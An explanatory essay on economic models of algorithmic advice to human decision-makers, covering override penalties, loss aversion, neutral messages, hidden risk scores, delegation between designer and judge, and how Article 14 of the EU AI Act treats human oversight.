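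If both penalties grow without limit, the judge always follows the algorithm and the designer's loss is 0.25. The designer would have the same loss with the judge alone or the algorithm alone, so the penalties eliminate the whole benefit of combining the two.

Only an unlimited penalty does this because the judge in this example is often certain or nearly certain. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a penalty on mistakes cannot affect someone who is sure of the state, and matters more when every choice carries a substantial risk of error. In their second example, the probability of the bad state is $(H+M)/2$. When the algorithm recommends "safe", the judge's posterior probability of the bad state is never below 37.5%, even at $H = 0$. Setting $\Delta_{II} = 2/3$ makes his threshold 37.5% too, so he detains practically everyone with that recommendation. By symmetry, $\Delta_I = 2/3$ makes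 him release practically everyone after "risky". Together, these penalties raise the designer's loss from 0.344 to 0.375, which is what she would lose if he had no algorithm. In the first example, the same two penalties eliminate only about 6% of the algorithm's benefit. Bail is surely closer to the second example, since no judge can be nearly certain about most defendants.

### When advice is worse than none

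Being able to ignore advice protects a judge from bad recommendations only if he faces no penalty for ignoring them. If he does face a penalty, a recommendation can make his decisions worse when it is based on much less information than he has.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 defendants are in the bad state and that each error causes a loss of 1. The judge's impression in court is right for 80% of defendants in each state, and the algorithm is right for 60%. Within each state, the judge's errors are independent of the algorithm's. Without a penalty, the judge would make 200 mistakes with or without the algorithm, because its recommendation is too weak to change his mind.

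When both penalties are 2, the judge detains the 220 defendants who made a reassuring impression but have a "safe" recommendation. Of these, 60 are in the bad state and 160 in the good one. Releasing them would mean 60 mistakes, but each would feel three times as bad, so together they would feel as bad as 180 mistakes without a penalty. Detaining them means 160 mistakes with no penalty. He therefore makes 100 more mistakes than he would by releasing them, and another 100 in the mirror-image group, whom he releases despite a worrying impression. In total he makes 400 mistakes, twice as many as without the algorithm.

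The designer could avoid this harm by outputting "safe" for everyone. The recommendation would then contain no information, and a reassuring defendant's risk would be 20%, below the judge's threshold of 25%. But with penalties of 6, this fails because the judge's threshold after "safe" is 12.5%, and a reassuring defendant's risk is at least 14% even if the algorithm's information is favourable. The judge therefore follows every recommendation. Since the algorithm is right only 60% of the time, no rule for choosing between the two recommendations can produce fewer than 400 mistakes.

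McLaughlin and Spiess also use very large penalties and an algorithm much less informed than the judge to prove their general result. They show that advice can be worse than no advice whatever the designer recommends, but not that it usually is. In the bail example from the start of the first section, the judge's loss was 440 without the algorithm and 400 with blind adherence, so no penalty could make those recommendations harmful overall.

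### Why a judge might expect a penalty

One explanation for the penalty is institutional. Bad outcomes can lead to audits, complaints and lawsuits, and a decision that went against a recommendation is harder to defend. McLaughlin and Spiess give the example of malpractice law, under which a doctor who has harmed a patient may need to show that the treatment followed accepted practice. An algorithm's recommendation can come to represent that practice. Similarly, a manager can more easily explain hiring someone who performs badly if that person did well on the pre-employment test.

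The argument is less direct for judges. Their formal evaluators assess the reasoning in written opinions and are not supposed to consider how individual cases turned out. But they often know the outcome, which the judge did not know when writing the opinion, and this may affect how good the judge's reasons look to them. A judge who departs from a recommendation would also have to explain why in the opinion.

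All these pressures apply mainly to mistakes made by taking the risky action. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may have trouble with an insurer but is unlikely to be sued. A manager who rejects a good applicant never sees how well that person would have done the job. If a judge detains a harmless defendant against a "risky" recommendation to release, nobody can observe that the defendant would have committed no crime. So $\Delta_{II}$ may be large while $\Delta_I$ is close to zero.

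A lopsided penalty changes the number of detentions as well as their accuracy. In the uniform example with equal costs, the judge detains half of all defendants if there is no penalty, 56% with $\Delta_{II} = 2$ and $\Delta_I = 0$, and 62.5% with an unlimited $\Delta_{II}$. The penalty alone causes this increase, but an observer might conclude that the algorithm had uncovered more danger or that the judge had become harsher.

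The other explanation is psychological and comes from *prospect theory*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people judge an outcome against a reference point, and a loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size. McLaughlin and Spiess use the result of following the recommendation as the reference point and multiply losses relative to it by a factor $\lambda > 1$.

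Suppose the recommendation is "safe". If the judge detains, he gets exactly the reference outcome, so he feels neither a gain nor a loss. If he releases and the state is good, he has avoided a needless detention, which is a gain of $c_I$. If he releases and the state is bad, he has caused a harm that the recommendation would have prevented, which feels like a loss of $\lambda c_{II}$. He therefore releases if

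$$\lambda\,c_{II}\,p \le c_I\,(1-p), \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p \le \frac{c_I}{c_I + \lambda\,c_{II}}.$$

This is the earlier threshold $p^{\text{safe}}$ with $c_{II} + \Delta_{II} = \lambda c_{II}$. The same steps after "risky" give $c_I + \Delta_I = \lambda c_I$. Hence

$$\Delta_I = (\lambda - 1)\,c_I, \qquad \Delta_{II} = (\lambda - 1)\,c_{II}.$$

The two models are equivalent only in the choices they predict. A loss-averse judge who follows bad advice feels no loss in this derivation, but in the original model he feels the ordinary disutility of the error.

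Loss aversion divides the judge's threshold odds by $\lambda$ after "safe" and multiplies them by $\lambda$ after "risky". If $c_I = 1$, $c_{II} = 3$ and $\lambda = 2$, the designer's threshold odds are 1 to 3, while the judge's are 1 to 6 (a probability of 14%) after "safe" and 2 to 3 (40%) after "risky".

The two explanations differ about $\Delta_I$. Loss aversion makes the penalties proportional to the harms, so $\Delta_{II}$ is larger when a bad release is worse than a needless detention, but $\Delta_I$ cannot be zero unless $\Delta_{II}$ is too. An institution might penalise only bad releases, which would make $\Delta_I$ zero. If judges follow "safe" recommendations too often but treat "risky" ones exactly as the designer would, that is evidence for the institutional explanation. Loss aversion could produce a similar pattern if judges mind errors less when they won't learn of them, because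 a judge who detains never finds out whether he made a mistake. The derivation rules this out by assuming that he minds an error equally either way.

The distinction matters because an institution can change its audits more easily than a judge's attitude to loss. But neither explanation gives the size of the penalty, which the designer needs to predict the judge's behaviour. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity*, a later paper by the same two researchers, no longer assumes a penalty. It describes a person by the decision he makes without a recommendation and by whether he complies with one. The main restriction is that recommending an action never makes anyone less likely to take it. This model covers people who comply for reasons other than fear of blame, but it cannot by itself predict how adherence would change if a court stopped auditing overrides.

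### Penalties of other kinds

In the main model the judge pays only for overrides that turn out to be mistakes. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a flat cost for any override, right or wrong. Such a cost might represent a form that he has to fill in whenever he departs from the recommendation. If the cost is $d$, he releases after "safe" when $p\,c_{II} + d \le (1-p)\,c_I$. The two thresholds become

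$$p^{\text{safe}} = \frac{c_I - d}{c_I + c_{II}}, \qquad p^{\text{risky}} = \frac{c_I + d}{c_I + c_{II}},$$

as long as these lie between 0 and 1. They move in the same directions as before, so the results about adherence and the designer's loss still hold.

A flat penalty for deviating differs from a penalty on mistakes when the judge is certain. If $d$ is greater than $c_I$ and the algorithm recommends detention, he detains even a defendant he knows to be harmless, because the penalty for releasing him outweighs the loss from the error. A penalty on mistakes, however large, could never have this effect. McLaughlin and Spiess think the flat penalty is less realistic in their main applications, but it fits a designer who deliberately penalizes people for deviating.

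Effort can also act like a fixed penalty. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person either accepts the AI's answer or makes the effort to solve the problem unaided. The person may rationally accept the AI's answer even when their own would be more accurate, because the gain in accuracy is too small to justify the effort. An employer who judges workers by how many cases they complete can unintentionally create a similar penalty, since overrides take time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists, as a principle of human oversight, that overriding should carry no career penalty under such a metric.

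The judge may also feel a penalty when the algorithm gives him only a risk score, if he treats a high score as an implied recommendation to detain. Suppose that in the second uniform example he sees the full score, costs are equal, and the penalties for contradicting the implied recommendation are 2/3. The designer's loss is then 0.354, compared with 0.333 without penalties and 0.375 without the algorithm. The penalties halve the algorithm's benefit in this example, whereas they eliminated it when the judge saw only a binary recommendation.

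The losses so far exclude the penalty because the designer does not bear it, but a hospital that pays its doctors' legal costs might include it. If the designer counts the whole penalty as her own loss, the judge makes the choices she wants, so he no longer over-adheres by her standards. She is still worse off than if the penalty did not exist. In the first uniform example with $\Delta_{II} = 2$, her loss is 0.156 when she includes the penalty, compared with 0.141 when she does not and 0.125 when there is none. A flat penalty of 0.5 for overriding "safe" would lead to the same decisions, but her loss including the penalty would be 0.172, since the judge would incur it for correct overrides as well.

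### When the judge's own costs differ from the designer's

The argument that over-adherence always hurts the designer relies on the judge having the same costs, $c_I$ and $c_{II}$, as she does. McLaughlin and Spiess note that if the judge's costs differ from the designer's, a penalty may improve his decisions, even though his actions then reveal less of what he knows.

Suppose the designer regards a bad release as three times as harmful as a needless detention, but the judge regards them as equally harmful. The designer's threshold is 25% and the judge's is 50%, so he releases too many people. In the first uniform example, with the split at $M = 1/2$, her loss is 0.25 with this judge and would be 0.1875 if he weighed the two errors as she does. A penalty of $\Delta_{II} = 2$ lowers his threshold after "safe" to exactly 25%. His decisions after "risky" don't change and are still too lenient,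 but her loss falls to 0.219, which removes half of the harm from their disagreement.

A larger penalty would make the judge too strict. With an unlimited $\Delta_{II}$, he detains everyone after "safe", and the designer's loss returns to 0.25. So even when a penalty helps, the designer needs to know roughly how lenient the judge is to set its size.

The penalty also has to fall on the right kind of override. Suppose a judge regards a bad release as nine times as harmful as a needless detention, so his threshold for detaining is a 10% risk. He already detains too many people, and a penalty for releasing against a recommendation of "safe" (detain) would make him detain more. A penalty for detaining against a recommendation of "risky" (release) would help. With $\Delta_I = 2$, his threshold after "risky" rises to $(1+2)/(1+9+2)$, or 25%, as the designer wants. But institutions are least likely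 to impose this penalty.

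## How the designer can change the signal to offset the penalty

A designer usually can't remove the penalty a judge faces for overriding her algorithm, because it comes from auditors, courts or the judge's own attitude to loss. But she controls what the algorithm outputs. McLaughlin and Spiess propose three changes: reduce how often the algorithm makes the recommendation that the judge fears to override, add a message that recommends nothing, or hide some risk scores. They show the effects mostly in diagrams, so the losses below are new calculations from their formulas.

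### Recommending "safe" less often

In the first uniform example, the state is bad when $H + M \ge 1$, and the algorithm recommends "safe" when $M$ is above a cutoff $m$, which has been 1/2 so far. Suppose each error carries a loss of 1. In the extreme case where $\Delta_{II}$ is unlimited and $\Delta_I$ is zero, the judge detains practically everyone with a "safe" recommendation, but after a "risky" recommendation he decides as the designer would.

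With these costs, a message that covers a band of $M$ of width $w$ leads to a loss of $w^2/4$ if the judge uses the designer's threshold. If he detains everyone in the band, all his mistakes are needless detentions. They fill a triangle with two sides of length $w$, so the loss is $w^2/2$. The "risky" band has width $m$ and the "safe" band has width $1-m$, which makes the total

$$L(m) = \frac{m^2}{4} + \frac{(1-m)^2}{2}.$$

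The loss is 0.1875 at $m = 1/2$ and falls to its minimum of 0.167 at $m = 2/3$. Without the penalty it was 0.125, so moving the cut undoes a third of the harm. A "safe" message causes twice the loss of a "risky" message of the same width, so the designer reduces the total loss by making the "safe" message narrower.

Under the new cut, a "risky" recommendation covers values of $M$ up to 2/3. This makes it less reassuring, so the judge releases only if $H$ is at most 2/3 instead of 3/4. With a limited penalty, his cut-off after "safe" falls too. (One sentence and one figure caption in the paper give the wrong direction for these changes.) Even so, the share of defendants he detains falls from 62.5% to 55.6%, because fewer of them receive the "safe" recommendation, which he is afraid to override.

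For a limited penalty, the best cut is

$$m^* = \frac{1+q^2}{2+q^2}, \qquad q = \frac{\Delta_{II}}{2+\Delta_{II}},$$

and the loss at that cut is $m^*/4$. A penalty of 2 moves the cut only to 0.556 and lowers the loss from 0.141 to 0.139, which is hardly worth the trouble. The shift is also smaller when bad releases are more harmful than needless detentions, because the judge's extra caution then costs the designer less. If $c_{II} = 3$ and the penalty is unlimited, the best cut is 0.571, and the loss falls from 0.219 to 0.214.

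McLaughlin and Spiess state a general version of this result. Under their three assumptions for cut-off rules and some smoothness conditions, the best cut rises with $\Delta_{II}$ and falls with $\Delta_I$. They claim this only for penalties close to zero and acknowledge "pathological cases" in which the cut moves the other way.

Even for penalties near zero, the result needs a further condition. With no penalty, the judge's cut-offs already minimise the designer's loss for any $m$. A very small penalty therefore barely raises her loss, and she has almost no reason to move $m$. In the formula above, the shift depends on $q^2$, and a penalty of 0.5 moves the cut only from 0.5 to 0.51. The published proof finds a first-order shift because one term has the wrong sign. With the sign corrected, the direction of the shift depends on how many defendants are near the judge's cut-off. Raising $m$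 reduces the number of defendants rated "safe", but it also moves his cut-off after "safe" to a lower $H$. If defendants are much more common at that lower $H$, the penalty could distort more decisions than before.

### Adding a neutral message

The designer can also let the algorithm output "neutral", which recommends neither action. McLaughlin and Spiess mention a sepsis-prediction algorithm that can return "I don't know". They assume that a judge who errs after a neutral message feels only the ordinary loss, because he has not gone against a recommendation.

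With an unlimited $\Delta_{II}$, the best rule in the uniform example is to output "risky" when $M$ is at most 0.4, "neutral" between 0.4 and 0.8, and "safe" above 0.8. The loss is

$$\frac{0.4^2}{4} + \frac{0.4^2}{4} + \frac{0.2^2}{2} = 0.10.$$

The third message lowers the loss by 0.067, from 0.167 to 0.100. For a judge who feels no penalty, it lowers the loss by only 0.042, from 0.125 to 0.083. Both judges benefit from the finer information, but the one who fears overriding "safe" also benefits because he receives that recommendation for a fifth of defendants instead of a third. In this example, adding the neutral message reduces the loss more than abolishing the penalty and keeping two messages, which would give a loss of 0.125.

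A neutral message also helps when moving the cut cannot. If both penalties are unlimited, the best cut is still 1/2 and the loss stays at 0.25, but outputting "neutral" for $M$ between 1/4 and 3/4 halves the loss to 0.125.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, with a neutral message available, some rule does at least as well as the better of the judge alone and the algorithm alone. The proof needs only two simple rules:

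- **Always output "neutral".** The judge learns nothing and faces no penalty, so he decides exactly as he would alone.
- **Always recommend the action that the algorithm would take itself.** Since the penalty never causes a bad override, the result is at least as good as the algorithm alone.

The designer can pick whichever rule corresponds to the better party, without knowing the size of the penalty or assuming that the two signals are independent. But she must know whether the judge or the algorithm is better alone, which is hard to establish when detention hides the outcome. The guarantee is also modest, since the combination may be no better than one of its parts.

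The guarantee matters in the last section's example of a weak algorithm and penalties of 6, where every rule with two recommendations led to at least 400 mistakes. If the designer outputs "neutral" for everyone, the judge makes 200 mistakes, the same number as without the algorithm.

### Withholding middling scores

Many algorithms show a risk score instead of a recommendation. Sometimes a label such as "detain" also appears next to the score, and the judge incurs the penalty by contradicting the label. The designer should then delete the label, because it adds no information to the score. The problem is harder when the judge treats a high score itself as advice to detain.

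McLaughlin and Spiess study this case in their second uniform example, where the probability of the bad state is $(M+H)/2$. With costs of 1, the threshold is 50%. The score is $(1+2M)/4$, which ranges from 25% to 75%, and the judge can work out $M$ from it. If he feels no penalty, he releases when $H \le 1-M$, which gives the lowest possible loss, 0.333.

If $\Delta_{II} = 2$ applies whenever the score is above 50%, the judge's threshold for those defendants falls to 25%. Their true risk is always higher than that, so he detains all of them. When $H + M$ is below 1, detention is the wrong choice and adds $1 - H - M$ to the designer's expected loss. Integrating this over $H$ gives $(1-M)^2/2$ for each value of $M$, and integrating that over $M$ from 1/2 to 1 gives $1/48$, or 0.021. The loss is therefore 0.354. The added loss comes from Type I errors, although they are labeled Type II in the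 caption to the paper's diagram.

Suppose the designer hides the score whenever $M$ is within $\varepsilon$ of 1/2. The hidden scores average 50%, and McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the judge treats silence as a score of 50%, which recommends neither action. He then releases if $H \le 1/2$. This is the wrong cut-off for most of the hidden cases, but not by much. The extra loss compared with the ideal is

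$$\frac{\varepsilon^3}{3} + \frac{(1/2-\varepsilon)^3}{6}.$$

The first term is the harm from the missing information, and the second is the harm from the penalty where the score is still visible. The sum is smallest at $\varepsilon \approx 0.207$, which means hiding scores between about 40% and 60%. The loss is then 0.340, so hiding the scores of 41% of defendants removes about two-thirds of the harm.

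Decisions get slightly worse for defendants with scores between 40% and 50%, whom the judge previously handled correctly, and this adds 0.0015 to the loss. Better decisions about defendants between 50% and 60% reduce the loss by ten times as much. Hiding even a very narrow range of scores would help, because the added loss grows with the cube of the range's width, while the reduction at first grows in proportion to the width.

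This remedy resembles Bayesian persuasion, but McLaughlin and Spiess point out that the message here affects the judge's preferences as well as his beliefs.

The guarantee for scores is weaker than the guarantee for neutral messages. Hiding every score leads the judge to decide as he would alone, but only if the average risk doesn't itself imply a recommendation. Suppose 40% of defendants are in the bad state and the threshold is 25%. Hiding every score is then equivalent to giving every defendant a score of 40%, which implies a recommendation to detain, so the judge may still be afraid to release.

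### Whether the judge reads the message as intended

The calculations assume that the judge knows the new rule. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest several reasons he might not. For example, he may think the algorithm recommends the action it would take itself, or he may not realise that he is reluctant to override it, so he would not expect the designer to have allowed for that reluctance.

In the first uniform example, a judge who misunderstands a moved cut does limited damage. Suppose the designer moves the cut to 2/3, but the judge still believes it is at 1/2. After a "risky" signal he releases too many people, and the loss is 0.174 instead of the 0.167 it would be if he understood the move. That is still better than the original 0.1875.

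The benefit of withholding a score depends much more on how the judge interprets silence. If silence never carried a penalty, the designer in the second example could reduce the loss to 0.336 by withholding only scores between 50% and 67%. But a judge who knew this rule would infer that defendants without a score had an average risk of 58%. If he treated that as advice to detain, he would detain all of them, as he did when he saw their scores, and the loss would stay at 0.354.

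The neutral message has a similar weakness. With cuts at 0.4 and 0.8, it has an average $M$ of 0.6, so a judge who weighs both errors equally may see it as mild advice to detain. If he fears contradicting it as much as he fears contradicting "safe", the loss is 0.14 instead of 0.10. A cautious designer could instead use "neutral" for $M$ between 0.286 and 0.714, which favours neither action. If the judge accepted the message as neutral under either set of cuts, this change would raise the loss by only 0.007, to 0.107.

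Experiments suggest that people don't always treat silence as neutral. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. For some clinicians, the AI hid predictions that were likely to mislead and displayed a message that it deferred to them. These clinicians first had to confirm that deferral expressed no opinion about the diagnosis. When the AI deferred on a diagnosis, they failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% when clinicians worked without AI. Unnecessary treatment was about as common in both cases.

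Clinicians may have taken silence about one diagnosis as a "no" because they could still see predictions for the others. Among those who had never used such a tool, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points above the rate without AI, compared with 2 points above it among those who had. This suggests that people can learn what silence means, although those who had used one also differed in age and training. Everyone treated the patients without AI first, so the order of the cases may explain part of the overall difference.

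Withholding an AI's uncertain predictions helped people in a simpler task. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. The AI deferred when its score fell in a middle range, as in the rule for hiding risk scores. On those photographs, people were right 61.9% of the time when told only that the AI had deferred, and 58.4% when told nothing. Showing them the AI's uncertain prediction reduced their accuracy. Nobody faced a penalty for disagreeing with the AI, so the improvement must have another cause. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder when they knew a photograph was difficult.

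More elaborate rules may also be too hard to follow. In an online hiring experiment in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity*, subjects knew which role each applicant wanted, and the algorithm had data on the applicant's personality type. Subjects made 69.5% of decisions correctly without advice and 76.2% when the algorithm recommended the decision it would make alone. With a rule that gave no recommendation for two of the five personality types, a perfectly rational subject would have made 96% of decisions correctly. Real subjects got 80.1% right with it, about the same as the 81.6% they got with a simpler rule that always gave a recommendation. Both rules focused on applicants whose desired role gave the subject little information.

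The experimenters explained each algorithm on the screen, yet 376 of the 961 subjects who received recommendations got at least one question about their algorithm wrong. The better-designed rules had a clearer advantage among those who got every question right. Guo and Spiess similarly conclude from theory that the best algorithms for people who think about why they are seeing certain facts are more complex, and may confuse people who don't.

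### What the designer has to know

The designer has to know how large the penalty is to choose the best cuts. The table shows the loss in the first uniform example if she guesses wrong.

| Rule | No penalty | $\Delta_{II} = 2$ | Unlimited $\Delta_{II}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two messages, cut at 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Two messages, cut at 2/3 | 0.139 | 0.146 | 0.167 |
| Three messages, cuts at 1/3 and 2/3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.111 |
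| Three messages, cuts at 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.090 | 0.093 | 0.100 |

Moving the cut to 2/3 is right for an unlimited penalty, but it is worse than doing nothing if the penalty is only 2. Adding the neutral message is much safer, because either version beats both two-message rules in every column, provided that the judge treats the message as neutral.

*Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) studies a related problem in which the person's beliefs are distorted instead of his preferences. In one example, a sender wrongly assumes he is Bayesian and chooses messages meant to give him a belief of exactly 0% or 50%. The distortion gives him a different belief than she planned, so a scheme that depends on an exact belief can fail.

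Hiding middling scores is less sensitive to the size of the penalty. If the designer expects a penalty of 2, and so hides scores between 40% and 60%, but the penalty is really 2/3, the loss is 0.3402. It would be 0.3401 if she hid the best range for a penalty of 2/3, and 0.344 if she showed every score.

However, some judges may feel no penalty, and hiding scores can only make their decisions worse. In this example, their loss rises from 0.333 to 0.336, while the loss of a judge with a penalty of 2 falls by 0.014. A designer who must use the same rule for everyone therefore gains from hiding scores if more than about 18% of cases go to judges who feel the penalty.

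The designer could also use people's past mistakes to decide when to stay silent. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, trained a model on 6,250 earlier predictions about whether defendants would violate their release terms. Participants in a new experiment first made their own estimate, then saw the algorithm's score only if the model predicted that it would help, which was in 37% of cases. Their final predictions were more accurate than when participants always saw the score (0.781 against 0.770 on a quadratic scoring rule). But they missed more violators, 51% instead of 42%, while false alarms fell from 38% to 23%. A court that cares most about avoiding bad releases might not want this tradeoff.

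*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* derives a rule for a designer who has records of unassisted decisions but doesn't know how people will respond to advice. In the bail example, with costs of 1 and 3, she would look at past defendants with the same recorded features as the current one. The algorithm would recommend detention if at least 25% of those whom judges released were in the bad state, and release if at least 75% of those whom judges detained were in the good state. If both conditions held, it would recommend the action with the larger expected gain. If neither held, it would make no recommendation.

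This rule gives the best worst-case result under three assumptions. The first, as before, is that a recommendation never pushes people towards the opposite action. The second is that people are at least as likely to comply when they would otherwise have been wrong as when they would have been right. The third is that when people receive no recommendation or ignore one, their decisions are no worse on average than they would have been without the algorithm. The missed treatments that Jabbour and colleagues found are a reason to doubt the third assumption. Courts also lack the data the rule requires about detained defendants, because of selective labelling.

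## When the designer can also take the decision herself

In the models so far, the judge made every decision, and the designer could change only what she told him. Xu lets the designer decide as well. She sees the algorithm's score too, and in each case she can act on it herself or delegate the decision to the judge. Xu's motivating example is the child protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Reports of maltreatment with a high enough risk score go forward automatically, and a social worker decides about the rest.

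The game has four steps:

1. The designer chooses an algorithm with two possible scores, low and high, and commits to it.
2. A case arrives, and both parties see its score.
3. The designer detains, releases or delegates.
4. If she delegates, the judge observes a private signal, which also has two possible values, and decides.

The judge updates his beliefs correctly and faces no penalty for contradicting the score. The only friction is that his threshold differs from the designer's, and both of them know it. He gets his signal without effort, so the model doesn't cover whether having authority makes people work harder.

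### When delegation helps

Once the designer has seen the score, she knows the two posteriors the judge might reach, one after a reassuring signal and one after a worrying signal. Xu proves that delegating is strictly better than acting directly exactly when these posteriors lie on opposite sides of the disagreement interval, the range between the two parties' thresholds. The reasoning goes case by case:

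- If the judge would take the same action after either signal, the designer could take that action herself, so delegation gains her nothing.
- If his action depends on the signal but one posterior lies inside the interval, she would want the same action after both signals. Delegation then gives her the wrong action after one of them.
- If the whole interval lies between the two posteriors, he does what she would have done had she seen his signal. She gets the full benefit of his information.

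The following example, like the other bail calculations in this section, is new and uses Xu's model. Suppose the designer regards a needless detention as worse than a bad release, with $c_I = 0.6$ and $c_{II} = 0.4$. Her threshold is 60%. The judge is stricter, with a threshold of 40%. The score leaves the probability of the bad state at 50%, and the judge's signal is right 80% of the time in either state, so his posterior will be 20% or 80%. These lie on opposite sides of the interval. If the designer delegates, her expected loss is

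$$0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.10.$$

If she acts directly, her better choice is to release, with a loss of $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.20$. Delegation halves that loss, even though the judge's values differ from hers.

A judge who releases only when the risk is below 15% would detain everyone, because the posterior of 20% falls inside the new interval, which runs from 15% to 60%. The loss would be $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.30$, and the designer would do better to act herself. Xu also gives a simpler necessary condition: delegation can help only if the two posteriors are further apart than the interval is long. This judge meets the condition, since the posteriors are 60 points apart and the interval is 45 points long, so the designer can't rely on it alone.

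With the first judge, the right choice depends on the score.

| Score | Posterior after a reassuring signal | Posterior after a worrying signal | Loss if the designer acts | Loss if she delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 31% | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 20% | 6% | 50% | 0.080 | 0.112 |
| 50% | 20% | 80% | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 80% | 50% | 94% | 0.120 | 0.120 |

Delegation helps for scores between 27% and 73%, and hurts for scores between 14% and 27%. For scores below 14% or above 73%, the judge ignores his signal and takes the action the designer would have taken herself.

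### A better-informed judge can do more harm

If they knew nothing more, both parties would release defendants with a score of 20%. When the judge's signal is right 60% of the time, a worrying signal raises the estimated risk to 27%. The judge still releases everyone, and the designer loses 0.080, the same as if she had acted herself. When the signal is right 80% of the time, a worrying signal raises the estimated risk to 50%. The judge then detains people she would release, and her loss rises to 0.112. At 90% accuracy, a worrying signal raises the estimated risk to 69%, which is above both parties' thresholds for detention, and her loss falls to 0.056.

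Xu shows that better information for the judge can make the designer worse off when she has to delegate and both initially agree on the action he is less inclined to take, which here is release. A moderately informative signal can change his mind without giving her enough reason to change hers. Xu also proves that better information for the judge never makes the designer worse off if she is free to act directly.

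By contrast, if one judge's disagreement interval contains another's, the designer never does better with the first judge than with the second, whether or not she has to delegate.

### Why the designer may blur the score

If the designer could build a perfect algorithm, she would act on it every time and never delegate. Xu therefore assumes a limit on how informative the algorithm can be. Although the designer can always use the score herself, she may do better with an algorithm less informative than the limit allows, because the judge also sees the score when she delegates.

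Suppose half of 1,000 defendants are in the bad state, and the best available algorithm is right 80% of the time in either state. It gives 500 defendants a risk score of 20% and 500 a risk score of 80%. The designer releases the low-risk group herself. In the high-risk group, the risk is still 50% after the judge gets a reassuring signal, so he detains everyone whatever his signal. The designer would have released those with a reassuring signal.

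She can recover that information by lowering the risk that a high score indicates. If she moves about 69 randomly chosen defendants from the low group to the high one, that risk falls to 73%. A reassuring signal then lowers it to 40%, exactly the judge's threshold. Xu assumes that the judge takes the designer's preferred action when indifferent, so he releases the defendant. The designer's average loss falls from 0.100 to 0.086, although the algorithm now classifies only 76% of defendants correctly. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor uses the same method, making his evidence just strong enough for a conviction.

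The designer blurs only the high score, because she acts on the low score herself and blurring it would only add to her own mistakes. Xu proves that the best signal is as accurate as the limit allows on at least one side, except in one borderline case where it is best to reveal nothing. Which side stays sharp depends on the prior and on the direction of the disagreement. If the two parties swapped thresholds in this example, the designer would keep the high score sharp and blur the low one.

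The gain from blurring depends on how good the algorithm could be. With no algorithm, the designer would delegate every case and lose 0.100.

| Accuracy of the best available algorithm | Loss if it reports everything | Loss with the best signal |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 75% | 0.125 | 0.095 |
| 80% | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| 90% | 0.050 | 0.050 |

At 70%, the judge follows his own signal whatever the score, so the algorithm has no effect. At 90%, the scores are so extreme that his signal could not change either party's decision, so the two agree. Blurring helps between about 73% and 84%. At 75%, an algorithm that reports everything is worse than no algorithm, because the judge detains everyone with a high score and the designer could do no better than to detain them too.

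Blurring can backfire if the designer is wrong about the judge's threshold. Suppose she blurs the 80% algorithm for a judge whose threshold she thinks is 40%, but it is really 35%. He then releases no one with a high score, even after a reassuring signal, and the loss is 0.128, compared with 0.100 if she had reported everything. Xu acknowledges that a person's biases can be hard to separate from his private information in real data, and that users might detect a strategic algorithm and stop trusting it.

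### When a person has to decide every case

Xu's most practical claim is that a rule requiring a human decision can make decisions worse. With the 80% algorithm, such a rule has these effects on the designer's loss:

| | The judge decides every case | The designer may act on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm reports everything | 0.116 | 0.100 |
| The designer chooses the best signal | 0.100 | 0.086 |

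The loss would be 0.100 if either the judge or the algorithm decided alone. It is higher when the judge always decides and the algorithm always reports everything. If the designer can make the score less informative but must still leave the decision to the judge, she can bring the loss back to 0.100, but only with scores that leave every decision as it would have been without an algorithm.

Xu proves that whenever the thresholds differ and the judge's signal is never conclusive, there is a score at which delegation hurts. Real cases may seldom have such a score, however. In this example, delegation hurts only at scores between 14% and 27%, and with an algorithm that is right 70% or 90% of the time, forcing the designer to delegate would not make her worse off.

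The result also depends on whose values are used to measure the loss. Suppose the judge assigns a loss of 0.4 to a needless detention and 0.6 to a bad release. By his values, requiring him to decide every case lowers the loss from 0.100 to 0.084 when the algorithm reports everything. A legislature that trusted judges' values more than those of whoever commissions the software would have good reason to impose this requirement. If the judge shared the designer's threshold of 60% and decided every case using the full 80% algorithm, the designer's loss would be 0.084, slightly lower than she can achieve by blurring scores and taking some decisions away from the stricter judge.

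Xu suggests that misalignment may explain why people assisted by accurate algorithms often perform disappointingly. A judge who shares the designer's values but fears blame for overriding the algorithm could also produce these results.

### What Article 14 requires

Xu cites the 2021 version of Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act as a real example of compulsory delegation. The article does require that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. But the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, describes what overseers must be able to do. The system must enable them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance, interpret, disregard or override its output, and stop the system.

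The general rule does not require a person to approve each output before it takes effect. One provision comes close, barring anyone from acting on a remote biometric identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

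Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe this as the difference between a gate and a switch. A human gate must act before the process can produce a decision, while a human switch can change or stop a process that would otherwise run without him. They class the oversight in Article 14 as a switch, and note that many people read a different law, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, as requiring a gate. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) likewise reads Article 14 as requiring a human who can override the system, not merely one who is present.

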